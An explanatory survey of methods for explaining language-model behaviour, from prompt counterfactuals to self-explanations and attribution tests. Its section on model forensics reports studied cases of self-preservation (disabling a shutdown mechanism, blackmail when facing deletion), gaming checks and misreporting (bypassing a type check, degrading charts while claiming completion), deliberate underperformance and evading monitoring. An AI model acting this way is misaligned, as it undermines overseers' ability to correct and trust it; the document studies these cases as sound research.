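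An investigator who tries many edits will sometimes find an effect by luck. If 15 edits had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Karvonen and colleagues guard against this when they turn the experiments into test questions, which ask whether an edit changes the rate by at least 30 points. They use an edit as a "yes" only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as a "no" only if it was 15 or less. With 30 responses to each version, chance would almost never produce a 50-point change. The "no" answers are less reliable, because an edit that really moved the rate from 35% to 65% would show a change of 15 points or less about one time in nine.

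A large, real change in a model's behaviour can still be a poor test of an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues use three filters, all with language models as judges, to remove edits that change several things at once, results that might not be reproducible, and behaviour with no coherent cause. For instance, a story's hero may change from "Sarah" to "Anna" after almost any small edit to the prompt, and they don't expect anyone to be able to predict that. Their main conclusions stayed the same without the filters.

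Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured rates as ground truth, but not the investigator's written explanations. A language model writes the explanations, and many are probably wrong in part or leave out an important cause. In the randomNum case, the investigator wrote in one version of the explanation that Gemma relied on the names "rather than tracing the arithmetic". The experiments show that the names matter, but they can't show whether Gemma traced the arithmetic. Anyone can check the rates by rerunning the prompts, however good the investigator was, so Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results to test tools that read activations, and relied mainly on those results to train models to predict their own behaviour.

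### The smallest change to a prompt

CHIVE's investigator can try any edit it thinks of. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, instead search a prompt systematically for the parts that give the output some property, such as toxicity. They adapt the counterfactual explanations that lenders can give loan applicants, which explain a single fixed decision. To get a comparable value from generated text, they run the prompt several times, score each output with a classifier, and combine the scores into one number, s(x), such as the average score or the share of outputs with the property.

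Let τ be a threshold that the user chooses, and suppose that s(x) is above it. A set E of units in the prompt is an explanation if

- masking the units in E brings the score below τ, and
- masking only some of them does not.

The second condition is what Goethals and colleagues mean by a minimal change. It makes an explanation irreducible, but not necessarily the shortest. If masking one word changes the decision, no explanation can contain that word along with others. Two other words can still form a second, longer explanation, as long as masking either one alone isn't enough.

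In an example from Goethals and colleagues, GPT-2, an early language model, responds 100 times to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The average sentiment of the stories is negative. Removing "horrible" makes it positive, so that word explains the negative average. GPT-2 still writes a fair number of gloomy stories without the word, so a user who wanted very negative stories to be extremely rare would get a different explanation or none at all. Toxicity may occur in only 3 or 4 of every 100 outputs, so the average score would be the wrong measure, and Goethals and colleagues use the share of toxic outputs instead.

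The algorithm replaces each word or sentence with underscores, one at a time, and samples new outputs. It then tries combinations of the words or sentences that did not explain the output on their own, starting with the smallest combinations and skipping any that contain an explanation it has already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Masking with underscores also avoids a problem with deletion, which gives the model no sign that something was there.

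The algorithm draws 100 outputs per version for toxicity but only 10 for other properties, and 10 can be too few. In one test, two small models wrote articles from news headlines, and a classifier labelled each article as left, centre or right. The researchers looked for words whose masking left fewer than 5 of 10 articles on the right. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time, masking a word that has no effect will still meet this threshold 17% of the time. With ten such words, there is an 84% chance of at least one false explanation. If the headline's true rate is 80%, that chance is 6%. Running each explanation again with fresh samples would expose most of the false ones.

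### What a particular response would have been

A rate describes what a prompt tends to produce, but someone might also ask about a single response. If a model answered "yes" to one prompt, what would it have answered to a slightly different one? The simplest approach is to run the model on the new prompt. Other methods reuse the random numbers that produced the original response, which tends to keep the new response close to it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) builds on a sampling technique that adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each word's log-probability and chooses the word with the highest total.

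Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that running the model again with the changed prompt is, in general, the correct way to find what it would have said. Suppose a model says "yes" to the original prompt 30% of the time and to the new one 40% of the time. Suppose also that it decides by drawing a number from 1 to 100, and says "yes" to the original prompt if the number is between 1 and 30. For the new prompt, it might say "yes" to numbers from 1 to 40, or to numbers from 61 to 100. If the model drew 17 and said "yes" to the original prompt, it would certainly have said "yes" to the new one under the first rule and "no" under the second. Both rules give a rate of 40%, so no number of queries can show which one the model uses.

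Looking up how a real model's sampler works would settle the question in principle, but the answer would depend on irrelevant details. For example, some random number generators start from the time of day, so the same question could have different answers at different times. The fixed-randomness methods avoid this by replacing the model's sampler with their own. Beckers objects that this assumes one can replace the sampler without changing the model.

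The alternative is to treat the model as nondeterministic, with its probabilities as basic facts that need no hidden number behind them. The original response then shows only what happened after the original prompt. Every word of a response depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt changes, the original response carries no information about the new one. Beckers proves that

P*(Y* = y* | X = x, Y = y, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*),

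where P* is the probability of what would have happened, x and y are the original prompt and response, and x* is the new prompt. The right-hand side is just how often the model gives the response y* to the new prompt, which an explainer can measure by running it.

The two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 uniformly at random, whatever the prompt. It picked 1, and we want to know what it would have picked under a different prompt. The fixed-randomness methods are designed to have a property called counterfactual stability, which lets the output change only to one that has become more likely relative to the original output. Changing the prompt leaves every number equally likely, so under these methods the model would certainly have picked 1 again. On Beckers's view, it could have picked any number. Keeping the output close to the original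 makes it harder to find small edits that change the output a lot, but it can be useful elsewhere, for instance to compare several models with fewer samples.

The rates in this section are the same on average whether an explainer keeps the sampler's randomness fixed or reruns the new prompt with fresh randomness. An explainer who keeps it fixed and averages over many original responses still sees each output at its normal rate for the new prompt. The choice matters only for claims about one particular response, and Beckers gives a good reason not to base those claims on queries. Rerunning with fresh randomness also works with closed models, most of which don't let users control the sampler.

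### Was it a mistake?

Suppose a company catches an AI agent deleting the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would work around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives this example and uses "model forensics" to mean investigating which explanation is correct. The essay classes a harmful action as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intent.

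*Model Incrimination*, the paper that accompanies the essay, studies six situations in which agents do something worrying. The investigators begin by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to get ideas about why it acted. They don't assume this reasoning is honest or complete. They then test what each idea predicts by changing the prompt or the agent's surroundings. Nobody knows the true motive, so the investigators look for separate experiments that support the same conclusion.

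One case concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The agent had to add an automatic check to a code library, so that nobody could save changes while the code contained type errors, and then save a small change of its own. The library was already full of type errors, which blocked the agent's change. It was supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it found a way around the check. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". The investigators tested three predictions:

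- If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The rate fell smoothly as they reduced the number of errors.
- If it mistakenly believed that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes say so when asked what someone else ought to do in the same situation. It never did.
- If it knew that the user would disapprove, it might try to hide the shortcut. The investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, where the narrow option would miss the shortcut. It didn't choose the narrow option more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing every error.

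The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The first two results are good evidence of laziness. The third result is weaker evidence, because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. Such tests also need many runs when rates are low. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the shortcut rate from 13% to 6.5% requires about 320 runs of each version.

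The essay lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers have since found a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the models also had instructions to finish the problems, and the behaviour disappeared when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. A strong drive for self-preservation should have survived that change, although a weak one might not have.

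In the second case, which is harder to dismiss, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed someone in 86% of runs of a scenario in which it faced deletion. Its prompt told it to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. The instruction caused most of the blackmail, although it didn't tell the model to blackmail anyone, and the remaining 18% needs another explanation. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that nudges and conflicting instructions like these can create the behaviour an investigator is trying to explain.

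### Twelve factors in eleven settings

A broader approach is to vary many features of a situation at once and measure which ones matter. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, did this in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 settings in which a model could do something that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant sorting messages for a chief executive could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

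In these settings they varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model that pursues goals of its own. They included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what the humans wanted, whether the model faced replacement and whether humans would review its actions. The other six included an instruction not to misbehave, an instruction to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text. The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and fitted a logistic regression:

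log[p/(1 − p)] = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where p is the probability of misbehaviour, F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors, and b depends on the model and the setting. The regression measures effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 takes a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%. This treats a rise from 1% to 5% as much larger than one from 50% to 54%, though both are 4 points.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, reports an odds ratio of about 1.5 for each of two factors, a stated goal and a conflict over goals. Either would raise a misbehaviour rate from 5% to 7.3%. In individual models and settings where one of these factors had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time. Instructions not to misbehave and instructions about acting independently also had large effects.

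Järviniemi and colleagues also calculated how much of the explained variation came from strategic factors. They measured how much these factors improved the regression when added first and when added after the others, then averaged the two. This average is the Shapley value again, with two groups of factors in place of income and credit history. The strategic share was slightly more than half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. These percentages depend on which 12 factors the team chose, so the individual effects are more informative.

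Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made surprisingly little difference, which suggests that the models weren't carefully weighing consequences. But the prompts often conveyed this point subtly, while they discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs, so the models may have missed it.

Järviniemi and colleagues' first versions produced almost no misbehaviour, so they had to adjust the settings until some appeared. Such tuning can bias the results. If a researcher adjusts a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably reduce misbehaviour, but so will removing anything else, because the scenario was tuned with every part in place. The team therefore tried out their adjustments on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the settings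 are still artificial, and some models wrote that they suspected a test.

UK AISI says in its summary that the results support the claim that earlier incidents partly reflected genuine misalignment in those situations. The paper is more cautious, stating that it provides no direct evidence on these deeper questions. Its data also give a reason for caution. Some of the largest effects of goal conflict came from recent Claude models in a setting where the user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When there was a conflict, the models often failed to send the email, which counted as misbehaviour. But the transcripts show that they often asked the user for clarification first, which is reasonable when people disagree.

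Averages like these can suggest what to test after an incident, but they can't explain the incident, because a factor's effect in one run may be much larger or smaller than its average effect.

### Replaying an incident

To explain a real incident by resampling, an investigator must be able to rerun it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets out what this requires. The company must monitor its agents with few false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work. It must also keep the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, the agent may have used a live website or another outside service that has since changed. A language model could imitate the service's replies, but any difference from the real replies could change what the agent does.

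In a long run, the investigator doesn't know which of perhaps 100 actions to examine. They can restart the agent from different points in the run and measure how often the harmful action follows. If the rate jumps at a single point, they can find it by repeatedly halving the range. With 30 continuations from each starting point, this takes about 210 partial runs for 100 actions, instead of 3,000 to test every point. If the rate rises gradually, no single action is responsible and the search can mislead.

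The essay also describes three ways edits to an agent's surroundings can go wrong. An edit can change more than the intended factor, like the rewrite that turned a nurse into a paramedic. It can remove a factor only partly, for example by deleting a threat from one email but leaving a reference to it in another. And, as with leave-one-out, a factor may seem unimportant only because another one is enough to cause the behaviour.

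### When one behaviour fits several motives

Even a clean experiment may not reveal a model's motive if it tests the wrong explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers planted false and damaging claims about Anthropic, its developer, in the real ones. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had treated the planted text as an attack and ignored it, as it had been trained to do. An investigator who considered only the more obvious explanation, that the model was protecting Anthropic, could have run many experiments on its loyalty to the company and learned little about why it made up the results.

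Researchers can also disagree about why a model acted after many experiments. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored badly on a maths test, often because it read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to do badly. OpenAI's o3 has also underperformed on purpose, but a researcher who had studied it argues in the comments on *Why did my model do that?* that confusion isn't enough to explain this. The researcher writes that neither following instructions nor trying to satisfy an imagined grader fully accounts for the behaviour, and that o3 seems to have acted partly to avoid the consequences of a high score.

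The word "motive" is a simplification. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses it for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, without assuming that the model has humanlike intentions. Identifying a motive in this sense also requires evidence from other situations, since one incident can't show what a model does elsewhere.

*Why do models task game?* uses this approach to study "task gaming", in which a model only appears to complete a task. In one setting, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, but the automatic test of their appearance was switched off. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by degrading the charts, noted in its reasoning that the remaining tests wouldn't detect this, and submitted the work as finished. The researchers found that its beliefs about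 oversight affected whether it did this. In other settings, its beliefs about the grader's ability and about credit for partial success also mattered, so a fixed habit can't fully explain the behavior.

The model's written reasoning was less helpful when the model misreported its work. Before a misleading report, the reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only a remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers couldn't tell to what extent the misleading reports were intentional.

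## Asking the model to explain itself

A language model, unlike a credit-scoring formula, can be asked why it gave its answer. A self-explanation, the model's own statement of its reasons, takes one query, while LIME may take a thousand. It uses ordinary concepts, such as an applicant's experience, that nobody has to list in advance. The explainer can ask follow-up questions, and the method also works on closed models.

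A model's explanation of itself is another output, and it may have little to do with what produced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man, described as intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman, described as helpful and good at solving problems. GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender in its explanations. It justified one of its first choices by the younger applicant's problem-solving skills, and one of its later choices by the older applicant's experience of life and work.

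Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect a bias. The explainer should therefore treat a self-explanation as a hypothesis, which they can test by changing the factors it names, and some it leaves out, and querying the model again. One test may not be enough, because a model's explanations can vary between runs, as its answers can. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse. An explainer who asks for an answer and an explanation together may therefore explain a different decision from the one the model would otherwise have made.

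### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Matton and colleagues developed a measure called causal concept faithfulness, which compares the concepts that affect a model's answers with the concepts it cites. It requires only queries, and works like this for a multiple-choice question x:

1. A second model, GPT-4o in their experiments, lists the concepts in the question, such as the applicants' ages, and sorts them into categories such as identity and behaviour.
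2. The second model rewrites the question to remove one concept or change its value, and keeps the rest the same.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The explainer measures how much each change shifts the answers. This is the concept's causal effect.
5. The second model reads the explanations and records how often they present the concept as a reason.
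6. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal effects and these mention rates, across all the concepts in the question.

If P(Y | x) is the distribution of the model's answers to x, the causal effect of a concept C is

CE(x, C) = the average of D_KL(P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x)) over the changed versions x′.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so the effect has a size but no direction. A faithfulness score of 1 means the model mentions concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means it tends to mention those with smaller effects. A question may have only three concepts, too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues estimate the scores for all the questions together, assuming that similar questions have similar scores.

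In one of their questions, a rich man and a low-income man volunteer at a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must decide which of them is generally incompetent, or answer that this is undetermined. Each cell gives the concept's effect, followed by the share of explanations that cite it:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
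|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never their wealth, which affected its answers most. GPT-3.5's explanations also left out the influence of wealth, but it scores well because they always cited the concept with the largest effect. Claude's score means little because its three effects are equal to two decimal places. The individual effects are therefore more useful than the scores.

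They also show what the models left out. All three nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, the actions were just as ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models not to judge people when the question mentions a social group. When the researchers instead swapped the men's wealth, making the man who asked for help rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent. Its explanations never mentioned this bias either.

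The experiments covered 30 questions from BBQ, a test for social bias, and 30 from a medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on the BBQ questions and 0.50 on the medical ones, GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap a lot, so the ranking could easily change. A model with a higher score isn't necessarily safer, since GPT-3.5 more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o more often concealed the effect of safety training.

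One medical question concerned the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and insisted that she was fat. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude never cited it. It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less. This result depends on the edit removing her mental state without removing other relevant information. The sentence that describes her as alert also describes her as anorexic, and an edit that removed both would have taken away an important clue to the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

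### Asking what would have changed the answer

The explainer can also ask the model for a counterfactual. Suppose a model rates a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, but would have switched to low risk at 120. The model might wrongly claim that 130 would have been low enough, or it might claim that 80 would have been, which is true but leaves a doctor knowing little about the model's threshold.

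In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found both problems in seven language models. They had each model classify every possible combination of feature values in three simple prediction tasks, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer. Each task had two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations. They then asked the models for counterfactuals and tested each one in a fresh conversation, so that the original answer couldn't influence the new one.

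When the models could choose any change, their counterfactuals nearly always worked but were far too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but on the heart disease task its changes were, on average, larger than necessary by half the full range of the data. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

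When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the model's decision, the models often made changes too small to do so. On the income prediction task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of the answers were the smallest possible change, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Random variation doesn't explain the failures. For one model, 91% of the failed changes on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

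An explainer with query access can correct both errors. One query shows whether a counterfactual works. If a change works but is too large, the explainer can repeatedly halve the distance to the original input until the answer changes back. This finds a point where the decision flips, though not necessarily the closest one.

### Evidence that self-explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study paired questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, with similar questions that differed in at most two features. Eighteen models answered the first question in each pair and explained their answers. Five models then acted as readers and predicted each model's answer to the second question,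 with and without the explanation. The explanations reduced the readers' errors by 11% to 37%, depending on which model wrote them.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it wouldn't actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve and kill the men.

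Readers may also benefit from any sensible explanation, whether or not it describes the model's real reasons. For the GPT-5 models, the models' own explanations reduced errors by 35.9%, and explanations from another developer's model that had given the same answer reduced them by 31.7%. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the model explaining itself.

### Using stated reasons to guide a search

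Self-explanations did worse in a comparison with outside methods. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750. Each model was asked for a verdict, a score for the importance of each field or word, and a change that would reverse the verdict. Across ten datasets and three styles of prompt, the self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. The importance scores also agreed poorly with the changes the models proposed. When asked how they had worked out their scores, the models described different and largely inconsistent procedures.

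The outside methods were significantly more reliable but needed many more queries. One of them, CERTA, looks for a third record that would get the opposite verdict if it replaced the first. It copies values from the third record into the first, one field after another, until the verdict flips. It repeats this with many such records and gives a high score to the fields that had changed in most of the flips.

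Teofili and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called Ellmer. It asks the model to explain itself using each of the three styles of prompt, then uses the features the model ranks highest to guide the search for changes that reverse its decision. The explanations are about as good as those from the outside methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost. The method works best when the model at least mentions the features that matter. It would have worked poorly for GPT-3.5's choice of nurse, because the model's explanations never mentioned the decisive feature.

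*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) builds its explanation from the reasons the model states. It asks the model for the factors behind its answer and their weights, then fits a local linear surrogate, as LIME does, that predicts the output from those weights. If the surrogate shows that a stated factor has little influence, the model's account of that factor is doubtful. Chen, Ko and colleagues applied LAMP to sentiment, controversial topics and prompt safety. The surrogates broadly matched people's judgements of the explanations and, on a set of clinical cases, experts' assessments. That agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because people tend to approve of reasons that sound right. LAMP also can't reveal the influence of factors the model didn't state.

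### Why the studies disagree

In 2024, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Much of the later disagreement comes from studies requiring different things of an explanation. A model may correctly explain that it considers older patients with high blood pressure to be at risk, but be unable to state the exact pressure at which its answer would change. That explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers in many similar cases, but the model would still fail the test that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues set.

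The standard of comparison also matters, because a self-explanation can easily be better than no explanation and worse than an experiment. Mayne, Kang and colleagues compared readers who had an explanation with readers who had none, while Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with experiments on the model.

The studies also used different questions. Matton and colleagues took their bias questions from a set that earlier researchers had designed to elicit rationalisations of biased choices. Most of the questions in the favourable study gave models less reason to conceal anything. In the income prediction task, misleading explanations were more common if the paired cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, not that they were hiding a bias. Explanations reduced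 errors by only 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on the diabetes questions.

Karvonen and colleagues tested self-explanations on the surprising behaviours that CHIVE had found in ordinary prompts, such as Gemma's mistake about the randomNum function. The explanations from the two models they studied didn't help readers predict the effect of an edit at all. This was a harder test than a table with a few features, because a long conversation contains many possible causes. It may be closer to what an investigator faces after an incident.

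### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Models might explain themselves better with training. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on roughly 40,000 examples each. Each example contains one of the model's own responses, followed by one of CHIVE's yes-or-no questions about an edit to the prompt.

The researchers then asked about edits from new investigations and compared the trained models with Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. They scored each model on how well it ranked the edits that mattered above those that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus, even on conversations from a source absent from the training data.

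The training also helped the models to recognise the effect of hints, such as a user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. The larger model almost never reported an influence that wasn't there, but it still failed to report most of the real ones. It recognised only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had swayed it, and 45% of those in which a planted hint had changed its answer to an exam question.

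A yes-or-no answer about an edit has little practical value, since anyone who can query the model can test the edit. A full explanation would be more useful because it could identify a cause that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write out the findings of CHIVE's investigations. The larger model's accuracy at telling whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The smaller model didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, who made better predictions from the conversation alone.

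The trained models made confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and many of the claims were wrong. The training texts may partly explain this. The texts describe experiments and give the measured rates, and a model can learn to write in this style without running any experiments.

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, so that its explanations describe an earlier version of it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that the explanations can describe the new behaviour instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for drifting from that behaviour, though some drift remained. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described the new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without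 the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Each model was trained on only one kind of cue, so these results may not extend to explanations in general.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model that learns to predict its own behaviour may only have learned patterns in the training examples, which another model could learn just as well. Or it may have privileged access, meaning it can use information about its internal state that outsiders lack.

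Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test to distinguish these possibilities. They train one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. Both then predict what the first model will do on new inputs. Since both learned from the same evidence, it suggests privileged access if the first model predicts more accurately. They also reverse the roles, in case one model is better at predicting in general.

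*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested whether Qwen3-8B could predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Karvonen and colleagues applied the test to CHIVE's much more varied edits. The table gives the share of correct predictions, except in the last row.

| Study | What the models predicted | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
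|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Simple features of Llama 70B's responses, such as the second letter | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or a challenge from the user would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | How Qwen3-8B's answer would change without a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change Qwen3-8B's behaviour | No advantage | Equally good (Llama-3.1-8B) |

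The last two rows use the same pair of models, so a difference between models can't explain why only one study found privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues also found no advantage when Llama was the model being predicted, and they suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, both models may first have to learn the target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviour is varied, and an advantage may appear only after that.

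Response length may also matter. Binder and colleagues speculate that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the property in question. This could work for a single letter, but hardly for a long response, and their models failed to predict the sentiment of film reviews they would write. Li and colleagues' task involved one-letter answers, whereas most of CHIVE's edits concern longer responses. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the earlier study models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them.

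Other evidence is also mixed. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, even though the two models behaved the same way on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. Mayne, Kang and colleagues interpret the extra benefit of a model's own explanations over other models', between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, as a sign of privileged access. But the other models were only explaining their own answers, which were identical to the first model's, and had not trained on its behaviour. Such training might have closed the gap. On the negative side, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their responses are, no better than they predicted other models'.

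Until this is settled, an explainer has little reason to ask only the model that made the decision. Another strong model that reads the same conversation may suggest equally good causes, and the explainer can test both models' suggestions with the same edits. Even Li and colleagues, who found privileged access, recommend checking a model's account of itself with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

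## How explanations are tested

Researchers usually don't know the true reasons for a model's decision, so they test an explanation by checking its predictions, such as how far the model's output score will fall when they remove a word from the input.

Some researchers ask people to mark the parts of an input that justify the answer, then check whether an attribution picks out the same parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) objects that this confuses plausibility with faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an attribution that highlights the boat will match people's marks but misrepresent how the classifier decides.

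Researchers can also test explanations by training a classifier to rely on a known feature. They add a particular word to many training texts with the same label, confirm that the trained classifier relies on it, and check whether an attribution ranks the word among the most important. They then know the right answer, but only for flaws they thought to introduce.

### Deletion tests and fidelity

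A deletion test removes units from highest attribution to lowest and records the output after each removal. If the attribution found the units that matter, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the units in the same order, and here the output should rise quickly. The area under each curve summarises the result, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

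For the loan applicant who scored 0.9, there are two possible orders:

| Ranked first | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| Credit history | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.425 | −0.10 |

The test correctly gives a better score to explanations that rank income first, but the score doesn't depend on the size of the attributions. The Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.25 get the same score as the leave-one-out effects of 0.6 and 0.4, and attributions of 0.9 and 0.01 would too.

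A measure called infidelity takes size into account. The explainer removes a random set of units, adds up their attributions to predict the fall in the output, and compares this with the actual fall:

infidelity = the average of (sum of the removed units' attributions − actual fall in the output)².

The applicant's score actually falls by 0.6 without income, 0.4 without credit history and 0.7 without both. If the test uses each of these removals equally often, the results are:

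| Attribution | Predicted fall without income | Without credit history | Without both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (0.6, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| Shapley (0.45, 0.25) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| LIME with halved weights (0.5, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.010 |

LIME scores best in this test. Leave-one-out would make no errors if the test removed only one feature at a time, and the Shapley values would be exact if it always removed both. Sarpong and Commey describe the general result that, for any choice of removals, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit to those removals. An explanation method therefore has an advantage when the test alters inputs the same way the method does.

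### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing half the words from a review, or half the pixels from a photograph, produces a kind of input the model never saw in training. If the model's output then changes sharply, the missing words or pixels may have mattered, or the model may handle such inputs badly.

One response is a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which researchers mask the units that an attribution ranks highest throughout the dataset and train a new model on the masked data. They compare its accuracy with that of a model trained with random units masked. Because the new model has learned from masked inputs, a larger loss of accuracy suggests that the attribution found useful information. But the test takes a lot of compute, an outsider usually can't run it, and it examines a different model from the one that made the decision.

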